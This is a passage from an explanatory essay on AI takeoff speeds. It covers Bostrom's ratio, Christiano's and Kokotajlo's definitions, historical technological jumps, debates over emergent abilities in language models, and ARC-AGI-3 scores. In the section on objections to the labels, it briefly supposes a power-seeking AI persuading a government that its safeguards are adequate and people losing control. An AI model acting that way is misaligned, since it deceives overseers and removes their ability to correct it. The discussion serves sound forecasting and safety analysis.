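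The second is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold. These declines are direct evidence against Good's missing premise, but they don't settle the matter, because chips kept improving at the old pace while companies put far more people and money into the work. An AI loop would supply extra researchers by itself, though perhaps not fast enough. In Roodman's model, the economy as a whole can accelerate even while returns to research fall.

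Thorstad's third reason is that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, so faster thinking may leave researchers waiting for experiments or new chip factories. The fourth is that physical constraints, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, eventually stop any trend in hardware. Both are good reasons to expect an explosion to end, but a loop could run for some time before it reached either limit.

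The last reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the quantities it depends on. Hardware performance that doubles every two years improves about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This seems to be his best point, because a claim about growing intelligence has no definite meaning without a chosen scale.

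### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the two sides of this dispute into one equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system, whether from people or the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Good argued that optimization power, the top of the fraction, would grow, while Thorstad's second reason is that recalcitrance, the bottom, grows too. Both can be right, and whether improvement speeds up or slows down depends on which grows faster.

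Thorstad reports one of Bostrom's examples, in which a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and reaches infinity at 18. The example assumes that outside effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, that the system at first contributes as much as the outsiders, and that its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence. It also assumes that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. The table changes only the recalcitrance assumption.

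| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| halves (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| doubles | 15 months | about 2,100 years |

The times to the first doubling differ by a factor of two, but the times to thousandfold growth differ by a factor of more than a thousand. A few months of fast progress would therefore be little evidence of which row applies.

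Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level, for example that a finished program could immediately run on much more hardware. But he had no measurements of it and no unit of intelligence to measure it in. If forecasters infer recalcitrance from the progress they observe, the equation fits any outcome, because they can explain a disappointing year by saying recalcitrance was high. Carneiro's critics made the same complaint about population pressure. Testing the equation requires separate measurements of research effort and the resulting progress, which economists have since tried to provide by estimating the returns to research.

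## Fast, slow and discontinuous: the takeoff labels and their critics

Bostrom also sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of present-day humanity combined. His slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes, hours or days. During a slow takeoff, governments could react and developers could test each slightly stronger system before building the next, but a fast one would leave hardly any time to do either. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a 2020 post by Matthew Barnett, lists Bostrom's labels alongside about ten rival definitions.

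In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) instead measures takeoff by the growth of the world economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He adds that an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year one. Any other takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any boom on record. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expects someone to build AI that transforms the economy some years before anyone builds overwhelmingly powerful AI.

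Barnett points out that output might also never double within a single year, which he calls "no takeoff". He suggests growth above 30% in one year as a rough dividing line.

Other authors call takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as past progress would suggest. Barnett, who defended this definition, concedes that it is hard to apply to history. Someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth, so the Industrial Revolution counts as continuous only if the forecaster chose a curve that already bent upwards.

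Yudkowsky's "hard" takeoff is mainly about a single AI getting ahead, quickly outstripping the rest of the world's ability to control it. Hanson rejects that scenario, so people have called his view slow, although he thinks AI could make the economy double within months.

### One path, several labels

Suppose world output has been growing by 3% a year and then follows the path below. AI reaches human level at the start of year 8 and superintelligence six months later.

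| Year | Growth | Output at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | 105 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 |
| 3 | 20% | 139 |
| 4 | 20% | 166 |
| 5 | 20% | 200 |
| 6 | 20% | 240 |
| 7 | 40% | 335 |
| 8 | 100% | 671 |

Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate, because it lasts six months. Christiano would call it slow, because output more than doubles between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, well before the one-year doubling begins.

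Whether the growth counts as continuous depends on which earlier trend the analyst uses. At 3% growth, the doubling in year 8 would have taken about 23 years, so an analyst using that trend would report a discontinuity of about 22 years. An analyst using the 20% trend of years 3 to 6 would expect a doubling to take just under four years, and would report a discontinuity of about three years.

Bostrom's and Christiano's labels can also change independently. If superintelligence arrived six hours after human-level AI instead of six months, Bostrom would call the takeoff fast, but Christiano would still call it slow. If instead growth stayed at 3% up to year 8, Christiano's label would change to fast and Bostrom's would remain moderate.

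A path can pass Christiano's test and still look abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. If people produce a steady 100 units and AI starts at about 1, total output over successive years is 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The last step is the first one-year doubling. Output almost doubles in the four years before it, and a little growth in human output would complete that doubling, so this is a slow takeoff. But about two-thirds of the four-year increase comes in the final year.

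*Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson and compares the progress it predicts to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer. He predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

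Christiano's test does have the advantage that people can apply it to the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having already doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling in as little as 24,000 years, which would fit the beginning of farming. Neither case is secure, because output estimates for such early dates are mostly guesses about population. The Industrial Revolution was not one of the cases, so it counts as a slow takeoff by this standard.

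### Objections to the labels

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Impacts' studies and later led the AI Futures Project, objects to using world output at all. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI would cause both faster output growth and this loss of control, but he sees no reason to expect them at the same time. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. An AI seeking power might only have to persuade a government that its safeguards were adequate. It could also be far too expensive to replace many workers, yet affordable as an adviser to one political faction.

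Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. The example shows that a large shift in power can precede a large change in growth, but one example can't show which order is more likely for AI, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it.

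Kokotajlo would define a slower takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether small failures give warning, whether the public is alarmed, whether the important AI systems differ from one another, whether many projects share the progress, and how strange and fast-changing the world has become. A government would want to know about these conditions more than about world output, which Christiano's test uses. But Kokotajlo admits that his definition has no precise criteria, so two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the takeoff had been slow. Christiano's test would leave less room for such disagreement, though it measures something less important.

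Raymond Arnold, of the online forum LessWrong, objects to the word "slow" because people hear it as "later". In the takeoff that Christiano calls slow, each generation of AI helps to build the next, which may bring superintelligence sooner. Suppose superintelligence takes ten years of research if AI contributes nothing until the work is done. If AI instead makes researchers one and a half times as fast after the first three years, and twice as fast after the first five, superintelligence arrives after seven years.

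That comparison holds the amount of work fixed, but people who disagree about takeoff usually disagree about the amount of work too. Yudkowsky objected to a similar comparison by Christiano, who had written that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky replied that the effects come sooner relative to the date of superintelligence, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later.

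Arnold suggested "smooth" and "sharp" instead. These terms avoid confusion about dates but don't indicate how long the takeoff lasts. If superintelligence needs only about three times as much compute as the first AI that transforms the economy, developers might cover the gap in a year just by building bigger systems, without any jump. Another participant in the same discussion noted that some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than six months, and others only if it lasts more than ten years. He preferred to name a start and an end and estimate the time between them.

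A group of researchers including David Manheim and Daniel Eth split the takeoff question into four. The first is whether a feedback loop would make AI's abilities grow roughly hyperbolically over a wide range. The second is whether abilities would jump at around human level even without such a loop, perhaps because a lot of unused hardware was available. The third is how fast the economy would grow once human-level AI was a mature technology, and the fourth is whether many AI systems would be about equally capable or a few would be far ahead. The invented path above answers only the third question. It doesn't show, for example, whether the growth came from a single project or thousands of companies.

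In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare Bostrom's definition of takeoff with Christiano's. They note that the two can diverge if AI improves quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it. They use "takeoff" mainly for the speed at which capabilities improve, and treat the spread of AI through the economy as a separate question. They also distinguish people who expect gradual or rapid improvement from people who expect lasting bottlenecks, under which a decade or more might separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence.

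In their review, Sarma and colleagues describe Christiano's slow takeoff as continuous, which isn't quite right. If growth jumped overnight from 3% to 20% and stayed there for four years, output would still pass his test. They acknowledge that language models did most of the drafting of the review, which human researchers then checked and revised. The review is probably a better guide to how people commonly use the term "slow takeoff" than to how they should use it.

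Coarse labels still help people preparing for AI decide how much can wait until its effects are obvious. If a slow takeoff is likely, a government can reasonably expect to learn from early accidents and write some of its rules in response. If a fast one is likely, it needs the rules and the people to enforce them beforehand. Christiano defended world output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones, and even Kokotajlo expects some correlation between output and the conditions he cares about.

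That defence seems right but incomplete, because the amount of warning varies a lot between takeoffs with the same label. On the invented path, growth reaches 20% a year five years before the one-year doubling begins. In the example where AI output triples every year, growth reaches that rate only two years before. Both are slow takeoffs, but if people started setting up a new regulator when growth reached 20% and took three years, it would be ready before the doubling began only on the invented path.

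### Jumps in the history of technology

Whether AI is likely to break its trend depends partly on how often other technologies have broken theirs. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years it puts progress ahead of the old trend. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

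AI Impacts applied this to 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century. Many came from trends too short or noisy for a jump to mean much. After excluding those, 14 jumps of at least a century remained, across 12 trends. Ten events caused them, including the first great pyramid, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb.

AI Impacts treats its figure of 12 out of 38, almost a third, as a loose upper limit because it had looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate, quicker survey that found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those survived closer study, the share would be 8%, and the survey's author thought that might still be too high.

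The measured size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the curve used for the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which was closer to how warships had been growing. The hyperbola soon failed, because it predicted ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, while it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

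Whether progress counts as discontinuous also depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was equal to about two thousand years of progress in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. A ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable brought no progress in the speed of sending those.

Nuclear weapons are the example people most often bring up in arguments about AI. Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody before 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, but by 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

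The choice of curve matters even here. By Grace's round figures, explosives improved from half the power of TNT to twice its power over about a thousand years. If that growth was exponential, power doubled every 500 years, and reaching 4,500 times the power of TNT would have taken roughly another 5,600 years, compared with about three million if growth was linear. The jump was enormous on either curve, which is why this is one of the most secure cases on the list.

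AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar with the first nuclear bombs, though the evidence is weak. The bombs released far more energy per kilogram than TNT, but they were so expensive that they may not have released more per dollar. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements in them and usually find many small ones. The wider data loosely fit this explanation. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures.

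A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can make almost any discontinuity disappear by picking the right measure and period. The objection is fair. In 1945 the price of a ton of explosive power hadn't changed much, but military plans still had to change because one aircraft could now destroy a city. Forecasters therefore need to choose a measure that reflects practical consequences, and choose it before they know the result.

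People also use nuclear weapons in a second argument about AI, which Grace warns against confusing with the first. Yudkowsky compares AI to the chain reaction that starts when a single pile of uranium passes the critical point. That reaction would have been just as sudden if bombs had improved gradually over centuries, so the 7,000-year jump is not evidence that one AI system would suddenly become much more capable.

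Some of the ten events would have been easier to predict from a different curve. Steamships had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been improving for years, but their speed didn't count towards the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. A forecaster could have seen the jump coming by following the speed and range of planes, but not by plotting only Atlantic crossings. Grace thinks the same was true of intercontinental missiles. An AI that can do nine-tenths of a job but can't be left alone with it might similarly have little effect until it learns the last tenth.

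Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends where that rate changed sharply, at least one of the sharp changes came with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that still needs checking. If it holds, people who see a jump in AI should expect faster progress afterwards, rather than the old rate resuming from a higher level.

The data include little about AI itself. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012, made no such jump either, but the trend before it covered only two years. AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero, because each must have a first success at some point. Its counts would therefore not include an ability that no earlier AI had.

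### Looking for a bet

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff at length online and tried to find something to bet on. Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's inference that slightly worse AI would have slightly smaller effects. He argued that an AI could have 95% of the technology of a world-changing one and less than a tenth of its effect. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps patients, because trials and regulatory approval take up nearly all the time. He expected world output to stay close to its trend until some AI could get around such obstacles, after which everyone would be dead and output would no longer matter.

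Christiano answered that progress is mostly gradual when a goal is obviously valuable and many people are spending money on it. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one, and in a large field people notice and invest in it before it overtakes the old one. A critic replied that this depends on what counts as a field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, someone can define the field narrowly enough to make it small. Christiano replied that a technology few people are working on does sometimes quickly overtake the best existing one at something people care a lot about, but that this accounts for only a minority of progress.

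He gave about a 30% chance to a takeoff that was fast by his own test, and 10 to 20% to the kind of world that Yudkowsky expected.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet because neither expected AI to noticeably speed up the world economy within a year or two, and Yudkowsky couldn't collect if he was right that AI would eventually kill everyone. They settled on a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

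In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem. Yudkowsky's forecast did better because he had given the higher odds to a gold-level result.

But the result is weak evidence about takeoff. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and Yudkowsky had thought it only about twice as likely as Christiano had. Suppose, generously, that gold by 2025 was twice as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff. Someone who started with Christiano's 30% for a fast takeoff should then have moved to about 46%, which still makes a slow one slightly more likely.

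Even that is probably too much, because neither man's odds followed from his view of takeoff. Someone who expected smooth but very rapid progress in mathematics could also have given gold a 50% chance. AI also didn't reach gold in one leap. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. Because gold has a cutoff score, a gain of one point can turn silver into gold. The Olympiad could have tested the two views against each other only if Yudkowsky and Christiano had predicted the sequence of scores and disagreed about whether it would jump.

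## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Tests of language models provide far more data than the Olympiad on whether AI improves in jumps. A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. By 2020, researchers had found that the average error of these predictions, the *loss*, falls smoothly as developers add compute, text and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores on particular tasks changed much less smoothly.

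### The list of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Wei and colleagues took the broader idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Their idea is close to Engels's law of quantity and quality, but they listed the model sizes at which the changes happened.

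OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion clearly did better. Some techniques also worked only in large models. For example, prompting a model to write out its reasoning before answering gave better results than asking for a direct answer only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

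Scores that stay flat as models grow can be misleading, because they may still rise at larger sizes. In the Word in Context test, for example, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without a major change of design.

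The thresholds also varied between models. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 tasks where two larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, had not, possibly because of better training data. Training models to follow instructions first helped at 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got a benefit at 11 billion with a different design. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the scale at which an ability appears isn't a fixed property of the ability. Nobody knew how to correct these thresholds for data quality, as engineers correct the boiling point of water for pressure.

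### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If every answer has three digits and a model is equally likely to get each of them right, those scores correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. The improvement per digit looks fairly steady, especially since the last step is a thirteenfold increase in size.

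In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the reported jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which counts an answer only when every step is right. If the steps are independent, a model's chance of success is its accuracy on one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Accuracy on each step | All 10 steps right | All 50 steps right |
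|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

On a fifty-step task, nearly all the visible improvement comes after accuracy on each step has passed 90%. If each generation of models makes half as many errors per step as the one before, starting from an error rate of 20%, the scores over six generations are roughly 0, 0.5, 8, 28, 53 and 73%. This rise is steep but smooth, and predictable from the accuracy on each step. But someone who saw only the first two scores would probably have concluded that the models couldn't do the task.

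A small test makes this worse. If a test has 200 questions that each take fifty steps, a model with 90% accuracy per step should get about one question right on average, and about a third of the time it will get none. The real figures would be less extreme than those in the table, because errors tend to cluster on hard problems, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the steps aren't really independent.

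"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that some abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how they are measured. The paper tests this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When each answer was scored as entirely right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure.

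They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed cases. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked by hand appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, as in the table, and the other if the model assigns more probability to the correct option than to any other.

The table's arithmetic doesn't explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, which may involve only one step. Each question is marked right or wrong, so if a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 49% to 51%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. But the total for a whole test jumps only if many answers switch from wrong to right at about the same model size. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared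 gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

The 92% figure has a weakness, because if most BIG-Bench results used those two rules, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the other scores showed no jump. They also point out that 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and ten families of models allow many comparisons (88,000, though they write a million), so some jumps would probably appear by chance. They claim only that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, not that language models can't have them.

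### When all-or-nothing is the right score

Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact matching could hide gradual gains. In a later post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that exact matching is often what matters to a model's users. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and not much use.

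Small gains in a model's accuracy seem able to cause sudden jumps in its usefulness. If payroll takes fifty steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, 92% of its payrolls will contain a mistake. At 99%, about 40% will. A company could reasonably reject the first model and buy the second, so its spending would jump although accuracy had risen by only four points. The jump is smaller if somebody can easily check the results. A model with 90% accuracy on each of ten steps completes 35% of its jobs, but 72% if it gets three independent attempts and a reliable test picks out a correct one.

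Wei's other objection is that a smooth score is most valuable if it lets forecasters predict when the all-or-nothing score will rise, and he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this. He also gave examples where a different score didn't remove the jump. For instance, even the loss had a large kink when models transliterated words from the phonetic alphabet.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam at many points during training, and plotted the results against loss instead of model size. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved. They call this value a tipping point, though they didn't show that the ability would persist if the loss rose again.

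If an ability appears when a model's loss falls below a certain threshold, a small model trained for longer should have about the same ability as a larger one with the same loss. Developers can forecast loss fairly well, so they could also forecast when a new model will cross a known threshold. But they can only find the threshold for an ability after some model has crossed it. Loss is also hard to compare between models trained on different kinds of text.

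### Changes inside a model during training

Some sudden changes clearly happen inside the model. The best-known example involves *induction heads*, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Suppose a story mentions Anna Kowalczyk, and the name "Anna" appears again several pages later. An induction head raises the probability that "Kowalczyk" comes next, even if the two names never appeared together in the training data.

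Two components in different layers of the model produce this effect. The first adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Kowalczyk" is marked as following "Anna". When "Anna" appears again, the second component looks for a word with that mark and copies the word. A model with only one layer can't do both steps.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early on. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th, and a bump appeared in the overall loss. Loss reflects small improvements, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't explain these sudden changes.

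When Olsson and colleagues changed the model design so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement also occurred at that time. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the ability. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, so induction heads may explain only part of how those models use earlier text. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a model trained on a simpler task. Its accuracy stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing between two labels, and then quickly reached 99.99% as the heads formed.

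Researchers can now partly predict when induction heads form during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives from a minimal task that the time they take to form grows with the square of the length of text the model sees at once, so doubling the length should make them take about four times as long. Anyone could test this on a length the researchers hadn't tried, though training on ordinary language is much messier than their task. For such training, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the timing doesn't depend on the size of the model.

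*Grokking* is another sudden change during training. A model first memorises its training examples, and only much later learns to solve new ones. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained one case in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small models on addition that starts again from zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The models saw 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. They soon got all of these right, but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when their accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%.

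Nanda and colleagues found that the models had learned to treat the numbers as angles and add them by rotating around a circle. The model they studied in most detail relied on just five frequencies of rotation. Removing these frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing nearly everything else slightly improved it.

The researchers then went back through the training run and measured how well the model would have done using only those frequencies. This score improved steadily before the jump. The rotation method had been developing while the memorised answers still interfered with it. The visible jump came when the training procedure, which penalises large parameters, removed the memorised answers.

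A change that looks abrupt from outside can be gradual inside the model, and an observer with the right measure would have had plenty of warning. But Nanda and colleagues could define that measure only after they had decoded a finished model. Someone watching at pass 5,000 wouldn't have known which frequencies to keep. Like ecologists who count only adult animals, they could have missed the warning by measuring the wrong variable.

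### Training time and model size

The formation of induction heads and grokking are transitions that occur as a single model receives more training. Wei and colleagues instead compared finished models of different sizes. A sudden change during training needn't produce a jump between sizes. If every model forms induction heads early in training, the finished small and large models both have them, so there is no jump between the two. A jump would appear if developers stopped training after the larger models had gone through the change but before the smaller ones had.

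For safety, developers need to test a model repeatedly during training if an ability can appear halfway through. If the ability depends on the model's size, even repeated tests of a smaller model may not reveal it.

At least one real threshold in size exists. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a task that requires retrieving information through a series of links. At a given difficulty, a standard transformer can't solve the task without a minimum number of layers, however long it trains. This is a strong counterexample to the view that every emergent ability is a mirage, and the prediction is easy to test. The result doesn't show that the jumps in BIG-Bench had the same cause. A model that writes down intermediate results can also reuse its layers for each step, so the limit on a single pass doesn't necessarily apply to a whole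 answer.

Percolation, as in the example of islands and bridges, is another possible mechanism. Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues applied it in 2024 to models trained on an artificial language. Suppose a model learns which properties go with which objects, and treat each pair in its training data as a link. While there are few links, the model learns only isolated facts. Once most objects and properties belong to one connected network, it may be able to judge pairs it has never seen. In the simplest version, a network of 1,000 objects and 1,000 properties starts to connect at about 1,000 random pairs. With four times as many properties, it needs twice as many pairs. A researcher can calculate this threshold before training, but only if the structure of the data is known, and the structure of internet text isn't.

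A jump may also come from chance differences between training runs, as Rosie Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025. Developers start each run from random parameters. Suppose a model either learns a task and scores 95% or fails and scores 5%, and that 10% of runs succeed at a small size, 50% at a medium size and 90% at a large one. The average score rises smoothly from 14% to 50% to 86%, but a developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump from 5% to 95%. If this explanation is right, repeated runs at the medium size will produce two clusters of scores with little in between. Researchers can check this cheaply on small models, but the largest models cost so much to train that researchers usually have only one run.

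Krakauer and colleagues would drop suddenness from the definition of emergence. They argue that in physics, a property is emergent if it allows a new, simpler description of a system that still predicts its behavior. Engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and mass without following each molecule, whether or not anything changed abruptly. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find a simpler internal structure that produces the ability. A computer program that doesn't run until its last line is in place improves suddenly, but Krakauer and colleagues wouldn't call that emergence.

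This is a better account of what would make a change inside a model important, and the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found seems to fit it. It is less useful to a forecaster because, as Krakauer and colleagues say, no theory yet predicts which tasks larger models will solve and which need a different internal organisation.

Textbooks and reviews have not settled the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites abrupt changes in individual abilities as a reason that trends fitted to small models predict large ones poorly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claimed jump is more convincing if it persists under different scoring rules, test questions and prompts, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

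### ARC-AGI-3

The most striking recent jump is on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so the system has to explore, work out what to do and then do it. The score compares how many actions the system takes to complete each level with how many people need, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

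When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was below 1%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to the foundation's page on the model. On 3 September, the foundation reported in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" that Astra had scored 62.7% on its standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, so the 37-point gap came from the software around the model. The 62.7% score is the fair one to compare with other models' scores.

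General measures changed much less over the same period. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one capabilities index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. The trend since September 2024 was 14 points a year, so Astra was less than two months ahead of it.

One reason for the difference is that ARC-AGI-3 was designed so that models would start at the bottom of its scale. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, describes the aim as a test that is "easy for humans, hard for AI". On such a test, models can improve a good deal before their scores move. For example, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 53% and Claude 3.7 scored 21% on the first version of the test, but only 3% and 0.9% on the second. The foundation didn't generally treat scores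 below 5% as meaningful, so a large difference between the models had almost vanished. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the second version, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

The fifty-step column in the earlier table rises from 0.5% to 61% as accuracy on each step goes from 90% to 99%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by a similar amount. The match is a coincidence, since ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency as well as success, but the table shows that steady improvement in single decisions can produce a rise this large. Reducing errors tenfold in six months would still be fast progress.

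Developers may also have improved at this kind of task in particular. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* warns that gains on the earlier versions of ARC-AGI may come mostly from training on huge numbers of artificial puzzles, and developers could do something similar with games. Scores also depend on the amount of computing used. Under the strict limits of a public competition, the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24%.

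Even if none of this applied, a single test would be a poor guide to general capability, because people tend to notice the tests whose scores are changing. Suppose that scores begin to rise on another test every two months, and that each test takes six months to go from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Three tests are then always rising quickly, and someone who reported only on those three would announce a breakthrough every two months, even though the average across all tests, old and new, climbs steadily.

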